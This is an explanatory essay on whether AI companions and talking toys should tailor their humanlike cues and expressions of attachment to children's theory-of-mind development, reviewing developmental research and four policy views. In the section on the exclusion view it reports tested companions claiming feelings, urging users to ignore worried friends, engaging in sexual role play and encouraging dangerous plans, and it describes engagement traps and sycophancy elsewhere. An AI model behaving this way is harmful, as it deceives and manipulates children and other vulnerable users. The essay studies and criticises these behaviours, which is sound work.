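# Adjusting an AI's Social Self-Presentation to a Child's Developing Theory of Mind

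## The question, and what theory of mind is

Theory of mind is the ability to understand that others have beliefs, desires and feelings that may differ from one's own and from the facts. Children develop it gradually, from their second year until well into primary school. During those years, many now talk with voice assistants, chatbots and conversational soft toys. An AI's social self-presentation is everything in its behaviour that shows the user what sort of social partner it is. For example, it may sound very human or hardly human at all, claim to care about the child, or ask the child to stay. The question is whether an AI should adjust this behaviour to a child's stage of development.

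A case from London shows how the question comes up. Emily Goodacre, Jenny Gibson and their colleagues at the University of Cambridge filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy made by Curio Interactive, and published their report in March 2026. One five-year-old told Gabbo about her family and offered it kisses, according to The Guardian's *AI toys for young children must be more tightly regulated, say researchers* (2026). When she then told the toy that she loved it, it replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided," according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*.

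That is plainly a bad answer, but a good one is harder to find. "I love you too" implies that a toy can return a child's love, and the child is still learning what friendship is. "I'm a toy and I can't love anyone" is accurate, but it may hurt her or mean little to her. The right reply depends largely on what she meant. Goodacre pointed out that the hugs and kisses might come from a vivid imagination, while one early-years practitioner feared that children would bond with a toy which "they think loves them back, but doesn't". Fourteen children are too few to show how common that belief is. There are four broad views on what the toy should do, ranging from matching the AI to the child's stage to keeping companion-style AI away from minors altogether. All four rest on assumptions about what children understand about minds.

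### The false-belief task

People use theory of mind constantly, mostly without noticing. In *Theory of Mind*, Wellman (2024) gives the example of someone who sees a woman searching through her purse and supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and thinks it is in there. To find out when children can reason like this, psychologists needed a situation in which a person believes something false. Otherwise a child could give the right answer by reporting the facts.

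*Perception of Social Intelligence in Robots Performing False-Belief Tasks*, by Sturgeon, Palmer and colleagues, describes the best-known test of this kind, the Sally-Anne task. An experimenter acts out a story with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a ball in a basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the ball from the basket to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for her ball. The experimenter also asks where the ball is now and where it was before, to check that the child followed the story. A child who answers "in the basket" to the main question passes, because they have distinguished where the ball is from where Sally believes it is. Children who fail say "in the box", answering from what they know themselves.

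Younger children consistently choose the real location on such tasks, so they score below chance. Their scores rise above chance during the preschool years. Wellman reports this shift in every country studied, though its timing varies somewhat between countries. The exact age is less settled. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies because newer experiments had found some three-year-olds succeeding, or had found conditions that helped them. Since 2005, other researchers have claimed that even infants grasp false beliefs, based on tests that need no spoken answer. The infant findings contradict one another, and according to Wellman most researchers still regard theory of mind as an achievement of the preschool years.

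### The usual order of development

False belief is one step in a longer sequence. In 2004 Wellman and David Liu published a set of five short tasks whose order of difficulty was consistent among preschoolers in North America and Europe. The easiest task is about desires. In the script reproduced in *The Theory of Mind Scale* (Success for Kids with Hearing Loss, 2014), an adult shows the child a toy man called Mr Jones and pictures of a carrot and a cookie, and asks which snack the child would like best. The adult then says that Mr Jones prefers the other one. To pass, the child must predict that Mr Jones will take the snack he likes, not the one the child likes.

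The table gives the five steps and one later one. The ages are approximate, and those for the middle steps are especially rough.

| What the child understands | Example | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| People want different things | Mr Jones picks the snack the child would leave | 18 months to 2 years |
| People believe different things | Two people look for the same cat in different places | 2 to 3 |
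| Someone who has not seen a thing may not know about it | A girl who never opened the drawer cannot say what is in it | 3 to 4 |
| People can believe something false | Sally looks in the basket | 4 to 5 |
| People can feel one thing and show another | A boy smiles at a present that disappointed him | After 5, often in primary school |
| People can be wrong about what someone else believes | A mother does not know that her son has found his birthday puppy, so she thinks he expects something else | Begins at 5 to 7, complete by about 11 |

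Children's own speech follows a similar course. Two- and three-year-olds often say "want" and "need" but rarely mention beliefs, while children of four and five also use "think", "know" and "guess", according to *Measurement of Cognition for the National Children's Study*. Culture changes the order a little. In China, Japan and Singapore, children understand ignorance before they understand differing beliefs. Wellman connects this with how parents talk, since Chinese parents speak to their children more about knowing and American parents speak more about thinking.

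Psychologists call the last row of the table second-order reasoning, because the child must track a thought about a thought. It takes more memory and language than the Sally-Anne task does. Reviewing earlier work in *Desires and beliefs*, Bianco, Cornaggia and colleagues (2025) put success on second-order false-belief tasks at about 65% by the age of seven and 100% by eleven. But when they read eight new stories to 59 Italian children aged five to eight, no age group beat chance on the stories that involved a false belief. Advanced theory of mind is what develops after the Sally-Anne stage, including the understanding of ambiguity and of broken social rules. It grows mostly between the ages of about six and ten.

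The last two steps come closest to what a child needs when a machine says it has a feeling. When a toy says "I'm happy," the child has to consider that the words may not match anything inside it. Passing the hidden-emotion task does not guarantee that a child can do this, because the boy with the disappointing present has a feeling and hides it, whereas the toy may have no feeling to hide. Seeing through a sales tactic takes second-order reasoning, since the child has to understand that the company wants them to think the toy likes them.

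### Piaget on stages and on living things

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided the development of thinking into four stages, an older account that still shapes how people discuss children and robots. In the sensorimotor stage, up to about two, infants know the world by sensing it and acting on it. In the preoperational stage, from about two to seven, children use language and pretend, but struggle to take another viewpoint. When shown a model of three mountains and asked what a doll on the far side sees, they tend to pick the picture of their own view. In the concrete operational stage, from about seven to eleven, children reason logically about things they can handle or picture. In the formal operational stage, from about eleven, they reason about abstract and hypothetical matters.

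Piaget also held that young children are animists, who attribute life and awareness to lifeless things. He asked them questions such as whether a stone would feel a pinprick, and identified four stages in their answers. Up to six or seven, children may treat almost anything as conscious. Next they limit consciousness to things that move, such as a bicycle, and from about eight or nine to things that move by themselves, such as the wind. They limit it to animals and people only at around eleven or twelve. Piaget attributed this animism to a failure to separate the mental from the physical, which he thought also made young children "realists", who take a dream for an actual picture in front of their eyes.

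Later research has weakened that explanation. Wellman notes that even three-year-olds can tell a thought about a dog from a dog, so they do not confuse the mental and the physical as completely as Piaget supposed. A child who talks to a toy does not necessarily mistake it for a person, either. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* (Festerling and Siraj, 2021), a review centred on voice assistants, cites evidence that young children who treat toys as human in play still firmly distinguish imagination from reality. It concludes that neither confusion nor pretending fully explains how children treat such things.

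The age trend still appears in *A Robot Is Not Worth Another* (Manzi, Peretti and colleagues, 2020). Italian children aged five, seven and nine saw a picture of a person and a picture of a robot. The robot was either NAO, a small humanoid with arms and legs, or Robovie, a more mechanical model on wheels that was also used in the best-known study of whether children think a robot can be wronged. The children answered 25 yes-or-no questions about whether the person and the robot could perceive, feel, want, imagine and know. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave the person 4.6 on average and the robots 2.7. Five-year-olds rated the robots about half a point higher than the older children did and the person about half a point lower, so they distinguished less sharply between the two. Manzi and colleagues suggest that younger children may attribute minds to robots more readily because of animism.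 The study used still pictures, so it does not show how children would judge a robot that talked with them.

Talk matters here because Piaget's steps depend heavily on movement, and a chatbot on a tablet does not move. It does answer questions and remember a child's name, so Piaget's interviews about stones, bicycles and the wind give little idea of what a six-year-old would make of it.

### Why people of any age see minds in machines

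Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or awareness, to something that is not human. Adults do it too, for example when they shout at computers or thank voice assistants. The psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors determine how strongly a person anthropomorphizes.

One reason people see minds in things is that they know humans best, from their own experience, and apply that knowledge to other things when something brings it to mind. Eyes or a voice can be enough, as Epley explains in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. A speaker that talks is therefore more likely to seem like somebody than one that only plays music.

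People also anthropomorphise because they want to predict and control what happens, a motive that Waytz, in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, calls effectance motivation. If a laptop crashes for no visible reason, "it hates me" offers a kind of explanation. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making sense by making sentient*, found that people anthropomorphise more when a thing is unpredictable.

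The remaining factor is the wish for company. People who feel unconnected to others have more reason to seek connection elsewhere, so the theory predicts that a lonely owner will more readily believe that a dog feels sympathy.

A talking toy can engage all three because it has a voice, its next sentence is hard to predict, and its makers sell it as a friend. The theory is also a reason to expect children of the same age to differ. If two six-year-olds know the same amount about minds, the lonelier one may still see the toy more as a friend.

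Adults, at least, can come to think of a machine as socially clever without thinking of it as alive, so anthropomorphism does not rise or fall as a single quantity. Sturgeon and colleagues showed 60 adults a video in which a NAO robot took a version of the Sally-Anne task. Those who saw the robot pass rated it as more intelligent, and as better at working out what people think, than those who saw it fail. They did not rate it as significantly more alive.

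### What an AI could adjust

An AI's self-presentation has several parts that a designer can change separately. Anthropomorphic cues are features that invite the user to attribute human traits to the AI, such as a voice, a name, a backstory, the words "I feel", or a sentence like "I was nervous on my first day too." An expression of attachment is a statement that the AI cares for, misses, loves or is committed to the user, such as "I missed you while you were at school." A bid for continued interaction is anything the AI says or does to keep the user from leaving or to bring the user back, such as "Don't go yet, the best part is coming."

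One exchange in the Cambridge study combines two of these. When a three-year-old told Gabbo "I'm sad", the toy misheard and answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." The researchers thought this might have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant. The toy claims to have a feeling and encourages more play, but it expresses no affection for the child. The other replies in the table, invented for comparison, show how the elements can occur separately.

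| Reply to "I'm sad" | Claims a human trait | Expresses attachment | Bids for more interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I get sad sometimes too. Go and tell your dad." | Yes | No | No |
| "I care about you so much. Go and tell your dad." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "There are three more games. Start the next one?" | No | No | Yes |
| "Being sad is hard. Your dad can help, so go and tell him." | No | No | No |

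An expression of attachment always includes an anthropomorphic cue, because "I care about you" implies someone who can care. An anthropomorphic cue can appear without an expression of attachment, and a bid can appear without either. The table covers only words. Gabbo's reply about guidelines expressed no feeling or affection, but Gabbo is a soft toy with a face and a spoken voice, and those cues were present whatever it said. An experiment that changes the wording and the voice together cannot show which one affected the child.

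### Age, stage and measured theory of mind

"Adapting to the child's stage" can mean adapting to the child's age, developmental stage, or measured theory of mind. A developmental stage, such as Piaget's preoperational stage, is a category in a theory that groups children by how they think. Measured theory of mind is how a particular child did on a particular test. In a large group the three rise together, so it is easy to use one as a stand-in for another.

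An individual child's theory of mind can differ greatly from what is typical for their age. Deaf children with hearing parents go through Wellman and Liu's steps in the usual order, but many have reached only in adolescence the steps that hearing children reach before school. Wellman attributes this delay to their being unable to overhear talk about thoughts and feelings, and notes that it is shrinking as more of them receive cochlear implants very early. Autistic children also reach the steps much later on average, and *Same or different* reports that their pattern of answers differs from other children's. *The Relation Between Emotion Understanding and Theory of Mind in Children* notes large individual differences even among children without any such condition.

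The result also depends on the test. Bianco and colleagues compare two classic second-order stories, one of which is shorter and has fewer characters. Second-order reasoning appears to start at age seven when tested with the longer story, but at five with the shorter one. A six-year-old could therefore be judged to have the ability or to lack it, depending on which story the psychologist used.

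## Four views on how an AI should present itself to children

Researchers, designers and campaigners hold four broad views on how an AI should present itself to children. On the stage view, an AI's self-presentation should change with the user's developmental stage. On the uniform view, users of all ages should get the same plain and undeceptive presentation. On the warm view, an AI may be a warm social partner to children if it is honest about what it is. On the exclusion view, minors should not have companion-style AI at all, meaning AI that plays the part of a friend, partner or character. The people who hold these views did not choose these labels, and some hold parts of two views.

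The table shows how each view might handle the five-year-old who told her toy that she loved it. The replies are invented.

| View | Possible reply to "I love you" | Would an adult get something different? |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | "What a kind thing to say! I'm a computer helper, not a person. Who else do you love?" | Yes, in wording and perhaps in how human the AI may sound |
| Uniform | "That's kind. I'm a machine, so I don't have feelings." | No, apart from harder words |
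| Warm | "Robot hug! I can't love you the way your mum does, but we can be robot friends." | Not necessarily |
| Exclusion | None, because she would not have the toy | Yes, adults may use companions |

### The stage view

Early-years teachers already fit their teaching to what children of a given age can do, which they call developmentally appropriate practice. Nomisha Kurian, an education researcher at the University of Warwick, wants AI makers to do the same. *Introducing “Developmentally Aligned Design”* (Kurian, 2025) sets out a framework with four parts. "Perceptual fit" means slow, uncluttered sights and sounds that suit a young child's senses. "Cognitive scaffolding" means tasks slightly beyond what the child can do alone, and "interface simplicity" means few menus and options. The fourth part, "relational integrity", concerns self-presentation.

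Under relational integrity, the AI tells the child what it is, for example by saying "I'm a computer helper, not a person". It never says things like "I'm sad when you leave". Visual cues show that it works like a machine, not a brain, and sessions have a time limit. When a child confides something personal, the AI follows a set procedure so that it doesn't replace a safe adult. Kurian wants developers to apply these rules from the start, by filtering manipulative language out of the training data, and to keep checking real conversations after release.

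The framework's argument is roughly that young children readily attribute feelings and intentions to things that respond to them, and can feel obliged to those things. Most AI products, however, are designed for users with an adult's attention, reasoning and self-control. A sentence that an adult would dismiss can therefore keep a child playing, or get her to reveal something, without her noticing its influence. Psychologists know a good deal about when children acquire the relevant abilities, so on this view designers can and should allow for children who lack them.

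Adjusting an AI to a child's understanding does not always mean making it less humanlike. For *Designing Child-Friendly AI Interfaces* (2025), Kurian analysed 52 Disney films, about 70 hours of footage, to find techniques that help children aged 2 to 11 follow what a character feels. Children in Piaget's preoperational stage rely heavily on exaggerated expressions and tone of voice, so Kurian recommends that an AI for children show its reactions boldly, with slow eye movements, a prolonged gaze and warm vocal feedback. It should also act like a playful sidekick who makes mistakes and tries again, partly because a fallible character gives children a more accurate idea of AI.

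All of these are anthropomorphic cues. A child who can easily read a feeling on a character's face may also easily believe that the character has that feeling, which would undermine the message "I'm a computer helper, not a person". Kurian derived the recommendations from films and developmental theory, and leaves testing them with children to later work.

Product teams that want to follow this kind of advice have little guidance on how to do so. In July 2025 the Digital Wellness Lab, which studies young people's use of media, brought together 15 American experts in child development, product design and online safety, with sponsorship from Harvard's Radcliffe Institute. Before the meeting, the organisers analysed more than 30 policy and advocacy documents on AI and children. The lab's *AI in Early Childhood* reports that much of the existing guidance treats everyone from birth to 17 as one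 group. About 66% of the coverage concerned privacy, bias and safety, and about 5% concerned the relationships that children form with AI characters. One person from the industry complained that designers expect a five-year-old to manage a voice interface because talking is easy. In this person's view, the hard part is understanding that the speaker is "a fictional, generative character, not a real person".

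Teenagers need a different argument because a fifteen-year-old usually does understand that. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, asks what an AI owes users aged 13 to 18 when it can speak to them like a social partner. The paper draws on talks with AI companies, consultations with experts, a two-day workshop called the iRAISE Lab and a discussion at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025.

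Neugnot-Cerioli observes that many teenagers can think "I know it's not a person" and "it feels like someone" at the same time. Teenagers are unusually sensitive to approval, and their responsiveness to rewards matures before their ability to control impulses and weigh risks. They also learn how to get on with people partly through disagreement, embarrassment and rejection. When a friend reacts badly to a joke, for example, a teenager has to revise their idea of what the friend finds funny. A chatbot that is always available and nearly always agrees gives them few chances to learn this way. On this view, designers should therefore limit whatever makes a chatbot feel like a relationship, even if its advice is good and the user has no false beliefs about it.

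To make this usable, Neugnot-Cerioli and the workshop's organisers sorted chatbot behaviour into three families of cues. Some of the examples in the table are theirs.

| Family | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphic | Signs of an inner life or of being human | "I'm sad" |
| Interactional | How the AI conducts the conversation, including agreement, flattery and help with thinking | Praising every plan the teenager proposes |
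| Relational | Explicit claims about a relationship | "Only I understand you" |

Each behaviour has a scale from low to high intensity, because a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would hide most of the differences between products. The workshop's participants, who came from AI companies, child-safety groups and universities, applied the scale to the case of a teenager whose best friend gets jealous when she talks to other friends. They compared two replies that both told her to wait until she and her friend were calm and suggested the same words to say. The more intense reply added, "I went through jealousy in friendships at your age, and I'm here with you". The workshop groups consistently judged that version riskier.

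The comparison is imperfect because the two replies also end with different advice. The plainer one suggests talking to a trusted adult if she feels stuck, while the more intense one asks her to report back to the chatbot. The participants may have been reacting to that difference as much as to the invented childhood. They were also adults judging on a teenager's behalf.

The workshop agreed on seven rules for users under 18:

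- no sexual or romantic framing, including in role play
- no encouragement of emotional over-reliance or exclusivity
- no ambiguity about being non-human, including hints of sentience
- no habitual agreement that takes the place of honest feedback
- cautious answers when the AI knows little about the situation
- a structured response to self-harm and similar disclosures, leading to human help
- no "engagement traps", such as language that discourages leaving

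The participants did not agree on how much empathy an AI should express, or on whether it may say "I want to help". They also left open whether general chatbots and companion products should meet the same standard, and how protections should vary with developmental stage. Neugnot-Cerioli presents the results as expert judgement, not as proof of long-term harm.

These rules depend surprisingly little on a child's developmental stage. Kurian's ban on "I'm sad when you leave" applies equally to a four-year-old and a ten-year-old, and the seven rules are the same at 13 as at 17. It is also hard to see why adults should have to put up with engagement traps. If the important prohibitions hold for everybody, designers could apply them without having to find out each user's age.

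A defender of the stage view can reply that prohibitions are only part of self-presentation. A five-year-old may need to hear, briefly and more than once, that the voice does not belong to a person. A fifteen-year-old already knows this, and a chatbot that kept reminding her could still agree with everything she said. The defender is claiming that the risks differ by age, so a single presentation would protect some users against a danger they do not face. Neither Kurian's framework nor the workshop tested this claim.

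### The uniform view

Supporters of the uniform view object to misleading cues whatever the user's age, because adults can be misled too. In 2002 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that people must delude themselves about what robot pets are to gain much from them. Noel and Amanda Sharkey later applied a similar criticism to robots for children. In Festerling and Siraj's summary, the criticism is that humanlike design tricks people, especially children, into overestimating what the technology can do. In 2011 a group of British researchers published principles for robotics, which included the demand that designers make a robot's machine nature transparent and not exploit vulnerable users through deception.

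Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. The AI does not have feelings and does not care about the user.
2. Some of its cues lead people to believe that it does, or to respond as if it did.
3. Designers choose those cues, and could choose others.
4. Giving people a false picture of whom or what they are dealing with wrongs them at any age.
5. Designers should therefore remove or correct those cues for all users.

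The sociologist Sherry Turkle raises a concern that does not depend on false belief. Festerling and Siraj report her view that such machines appeal to people's vulnerabilities rather than their needs, and that children who befriend voice assistants risk "forgetting what it means to be human". She considers a simulated relationship inferior to a human one, however much the user enjoys it.

Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, adapt the deception argument to today's chatbots. They define emotional plausibility as how emotionally appropriate, attuned or humanlike a response feels, whether or not the system understands emotions. Emotional truth is the user's sustained recognition that the system is not sentient and does not feel or understand, although it can still be emotionally useful. When a system is emotionally plausible but its user lacks this recognition,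 Bhat and Long call the result affective misinformation.

The sentence "That must have been hard" shows why they wanted a new term. It may be accurate about the user's day and still lead her to believe that something sympathised with her. Bhat and Long also note the reverse, citing earlier research in which middle-school pupils called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial.

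In early 2025 Bhat tried ten prompts on each of six systems (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Pi, Character.AI and Replika). The prompts ranged from a question about the weather to "I'm feeling lonely". Warm, affirming language was normal across the systems. Bhat and Long also criticise personal names, phrases such as "I'll remember that you like shorter answers", and text that appears gradually, as if someone were typing. One person's reading of 60 conversations shows that these features exist but not what users conclude from them, and Bhat and Long do not claim otherwise.

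They propose five principles for all users: encourage people to give up comforting illusions, mark the system as artificial, show uncertainty, reveal how it produced an answer, and treat the interface as a teaching tool. A company might replace a name like "Claude" with "Language Model Assistant", or have the chatbot occasionally say that it has no feelings. They say they do not want to abolish warmth or playfulness. Honest labelling can be hard, as one of their examples shows. They suggest telling users that "responses are generated instantly but shown slowly to feel more conversational", but many chatbots display text as they produce it, so for those systems the label would be misleading.

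The same presentation does not produce the same understanding in every user, which is a problem for the uniform view. Bhat and Long define emotional truth as something the user recognises, so a design achieves it only if the particular user grasps the point. One of their sample reminders is that the system has no feelings and that any memory it has is "not emotional or experiential". An adult can follow that, but a four-year-old who is only beginning to understand that people can hold false beliefs will probably get nothing from it. A designer who wants both of them to understand has to tell them in different ways, which already looks like the stage view.

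Supporters of the uniform view can accept different wording for different ages while insisting that no user gets a misleading cue. They still disagree with the stage view, which can allow a companion AI for adults, but not a child's toy, to say "I missed you". Meetali Jain, a lawyer for families suing Character.AI, made a similar point in 2025 when the company restricted its service for minors. She objected that it had left in place the design features that create emotional dependency, "not just for children, but also for people over 18" (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

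Adults sometimes knowingly choose a fiction, as they do at the theatre, and a person who asks a chatbot to play a character has arguably not been deceived. Bhat and Long's definition allows for this, because it lets a user experience care as long as the system clearly discloses that the personhood is simulated. The same could apply to a child who is pretending, if designers could tell when she is pretending.

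### The warm view

Caroline van Straten, a communication researcher, reached a more hopeful conclusion in her doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam. She developed scales to measure how close children feel to a robot, how much they trust it and how much support they feel it gives them, then ran experiments with primary-school children. According to the university, she found that children may consider a robot a potential friend whether or not they know about its technical limits.

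If that is right, the argument from deception is weaker. If children can befriend a robot while knowing what it is, the friendship does not depend on a false belief. Designers could then be honest about the robot and still offer its possible benefits, such as company for a child in hospital when no person can be there. Van Straten says only that this "may be possible". She also found that telling children a robot lacked human psychological capacities changed, to some extent, how they saw it and related to it. She suggests asking how little a robot needs to count as a potential friend, and whether such friendships are desirable at all.

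Festerling and Siraj go further and question whether the children are making a mistake at all. They draw on the philosopher William James, who held that concepts are tools people make to deal with the world. On this view, "human" and "not human" are useful categories, but a generation that talks to machines from infancy may find others more useful. These children may see a voice assistant as its own kind of thing, neither person nor object. An adult who says they are treating it as human would then be judging them by a concept they do not share.

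Festerling and Siraj cite suggestive evidence. Children rate voice assistants highly for giving facts quickly and accurately, but associate creativity and common sense with people. In one study, children thought machines could answer mechanical questions, but still preferred to ask a person why people help each other. In another, children expected an assistant to make farting noises on request, but were disturbed by the idea that it might laugh at the noises itself. A study of 240 people aged 3 to 18 found that an aversion to very humanlike robots does not appear until about age nine to eleven. The aversion therefore seems to come from what children learn about people and machines, and different experiences might produce a different reaction.

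"I missed you while you were at school" is still false, because it implies that something went on in the toy during the day. A child might have a good third category for talking toys and still be wrong about what they can do. Festerling and Siraj were also writing in 2021, about assistants that mainly answered questions and played music. A product that tells a child it loves her gives her a more specific falsehood to believe.

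People who hold the warm view can accept this and give up the false statements. An AI can joke with a child, encourage her, remember that she likes dinosaurs and join her games without claiming to miss her. Festerling and Siraj themselves say that ethical problems remain, including the close attachments that vulnerable children may form, and they want designers to address these problems one at a time rather than condemn humanlike technology as a whole.

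That answer addresses what children believe about an AI, but not whether they become attached to it. The teenagers Neugnot-Cerioli describes know what a chatbot is and still feel drawn to it, so honesty may not protect them from the harm she identifies. Supporters of the warm view have to argue that attachment to an openly artificial friend is harmless, or at least that its benefits are worth the risk. Participants in the Digital Wellness Lab's workshop disagreed about even the mildest version of the idea. Some thought presenting an AI as a friendly non-human character helps young children, and others thought it might confuse them in a new way.

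### The exclusion view

On 30 April 2025 Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families, recommended that nobody under 18 use AI companions. Its *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced the results of tests on Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other products, carried out with experts from a mental-health laboratory at Stanford. The group argued in Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Companions Are Not Kids’ Friends* that companions differ from general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude because they prioritize acting like a friend.

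Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* argues that companies design companions to create attachment and dependency, and that adolescents may struggle to keep that attachment separate from their human relationships. The safeguards also failed in testing. The report describes products that claimed to be real, to have feelings, and to eat or sleep. When testers said their friends were worried about how much they used the companions, the companions discouraged them from listening. Testers also got companions to engage in sexual role play and encourage dangerous plans. The group judged the benefits uncertain and far outweighed by the risks. On that reasoning, minors should not use companions at all, because adjusting a product's tone would not change its purpose.

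The group also argues for caution. Its assessment discussed one study that had followed Replika users for only a month, and The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025) quotes the assessment's warning about "long-term risks we simply haven't had enough time to understand yet". Supporters of exclusion would rather keep children out until someone has studied those risks.

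Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) helps explain why filtering out bad content would not satisfy them. It separates three layers of harm. First, companions lack guardrails, so some have encouraged self-harm or sexually exploited minors. Second, companies profit from engagement, so they use flattery and humanlike design to create dependence. Third, companions may disrupt children's social development. A content filter addresses the first harm but does little about the other two.

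Character.AI, a platform where people chat with AI characters, many of them created by other users, adopted part of this view in 2025. On 29 October the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, which eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, gives as the date the restriction took effect. Until then the company limited these users to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. It also introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters.

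According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the company explained the change by citing questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The change affected about a tenth of its 20 million users. The company was also facing several lawsuits, at least one of them over a teenager's suicide, and American regulators were investigating it and six other firms. Its decision therefore shows what a company under heavy pressure thought prudent, but it is weak evidence that open-ended chat harms most teenagers who use it.

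Campaigners welcomed the change but doubted it would be enough. ParentsTogether, an American parents' group, said the company had not made clear how it would enforce the rule. Jain asked what would happen to young people already emotionally dependent on a character when the company suddenly switched it off. Losing access can itself hurt a child who is already attached to a character.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, is the fullest reply. Ambrose argues that a ban would take away support that is available at any hour, including when a lonely teenager has nobody else to talk to. Enforcing the ban would require companies to check the ages of all their users, including adults, which would reduce privacy, and children would often get around it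 anyway. Ambrose also rejects comparisons with tobacco, arguing that cigarettes harm every child who smokes them, whereas chatbots vary widely and researchers have found no health effects of a similar size.

She also disputes that attachment is harmful in itself. Parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments to a character or celebrity, are common and can help young people work out who they are. Many children, for example, are attached to Elmo from *Sesame Street*. Instead of a ban, she proposes a "child flag", a setting that parents switch on once for a device to tell apps that the user is a minor. Parents would also be able to control time limits, rewards and flattering language.

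The comparison with Elmo supports the warm view only up to a point. Elmo does not answer a particular child, remember what she said yesterday or notice when she is about to leave, as an AI companion can. Ambrose concedes part of this when she lists, among harmful designs, a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" because a user has not logged in. Her defence of flattery is weaker. She cites research in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and takes this to show what people enjoy, but it is also a good reason not to let children's preferences decide the matter. Her argument about round-the-clock support applies to safe companions, and Common Sense Media's complaint is that the ones it tested were not safe.

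The exclusion view may have a more serious problem, which Ambrose does not press. It separates companions from other chatbots, but teenagers do not necessarily use them that way. In the surveys that Neugnot-Cerioli reports, 59% of American teenagers use ChatGPT, their most popular chatbot, and 35% of British children aged 9 to 17 say that talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a friend. A teenager who loses access to a companion can look for the same conversation in a general chatbot. Supporters of exclusion can answer that removing the products built for attachment still reduces the risk. But they would still need a rule for how the remaining chatbots talk to minors, so they would have to choose among the other three views.

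### The facts on which the views depend

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether comforting someone with a fiction wrongs them. Much of it depends on facts, beginning with what children believe. If a five-year-old who kisses her toy is pretending, the argument from deception loses its clearest example of a deceived child. If she believes the toy loves her back, occasional reminders will not be enough to achieve the friendship without deception that van Straten hopes for. If neither description fits, as Festerling and Siraj suggest, researchers who ask children to choose between "alive" and "not alive" may get poor answers.

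The stage view also depends on developmental stage predicting who is at risk, and there is weak evidence both for and against this. Common Sense Media found that users aged 13 and 14 were more likely than those aged 15 to 17 to trust a companion's advice, which fits the stage view. In the British survey, however, the share of children who said that a chatbot felt like a friend was 35% overall but 50% among those with special educational needs or with health conditions that require professional help. If loneliness or illness matters more than age, an AI that adjusts to age will misjudge which children most need protection.

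The stage and uniform views both assume that a plainer AI leads children to think or behave differently. If children befriend a talking machine almost regardless of what it says about itself, honest wording would do little to prevent attachment, and the practical choice would be between accepting warm machines and keeping children away from them.

The four views agree more about the language of attachment than their labels suggest. Kurian, Neugnot-Cerioli and Ambrose all object to an AI that acts hurt when a child stays away. They disagree about milder phrases such as "I'm here for you", which might make a frightened teenager more willing to seek help or less willing to look for it elsewhere. The iRAISE Lab left this question open for lack of evidence. To settle it, researchers would have to vary expressions of attachment separately from attempts to keep the child interacting.

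An AI can adjust to a child's stage only if it can find out what that stage is. Exclusion requires knowing only whether a user is under 18, which is already difficult in practice. The stage view requires a finer judgement, possibly about a child who shares a tablet with her brother and whose theory of mind is a year behind or ahead of what is typical for her age. The uniform view requires no such information, which gives it a practical advantage even for people unconvinced by its moral argument.

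## What children take robots and chatbots to be, and which feelings they give them

Children know a good deal about the difference between animals and objects before they start school. By three, they say that animals breathe, grow and have organs, and that objects do not. They also know that animals can have feelings and objects cannot. Three- and four-year-olds assume that animals move themselves, but they attribute an object's movement to batteries or electricity. A talking toy is hard to classify because it runs on a battery but answers when a child speaks to it.

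### The new-category hypothesis

In 2004, well before voice assistants became common, Peter Kahn and his colleagues suggested that children might come to treat lifelike robots as a new ontological category. Ontological categories are the broadest classes into which people sort things, such as living things and artefacts. A child who thinks this way believes a robot dog may think and feel without being alive.

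*Behaving as or behaving as if* (Severson and Carlson, 2010) reviewed the research behind the idea, which included a 2007 comparison by Jipson and Gelman of children's ideas about robots and rodents. In studies like this, children as young as four rarely said a robot was alive or had biological properties, but they did say it could perceive, think and have emotions. These answers suggest that the children saw the robot as neither an animal, which would have biological properties, nor an ordinary object, which would have no emotions.

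Lifelike behaviour seems to affect only some of children's beliefs about a robot. In Somanader (2008), *Children use appearance and origin of motion to categorize robots*, preschoolers saw one of three robots that differed in how closely they resembled a living thing. The more lifelike the robot's behaviour, the more often children said yes to questions about its psychology, but their answers about its biology and machinery stayed the same.

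Severson and Carlson list five kinds of evidence that the hypothesis needs:

- children give robots a mixture of properties that fits neither living things nor ordinary objects
- they mean what they say and are not pretending
- they think of the robot as doing what a mind does by other means, much as a fish breathes with gills
- they go on attributing these properties as they grow up, perhaps in a more sophisticated form
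- children who grow up with lifelike robots see them this way more often than earlier generations did

Children clearly give robots such mixtures of traits. In one study of 7- to 15-year-olds who had played with a robot dog, 21% said that it was alive, 74% that it could have feelings and 83% that it could be their friend. Some evidence also suggests that children think a robot's mind works differently from theirs. Scaife and van Duuren found in 1995 that five-year-olds thought people had brains and robots did not, while seven- and eleven-year-olds thought a robot had a brain, though not one identical to a person's. To compare generations, researchers would have to follow several groups of children for years. The hypothesis runs into difficulty with the other two requirements, that children mean what they say and that they do not grow out of it.

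### Confusion, pretence and belief

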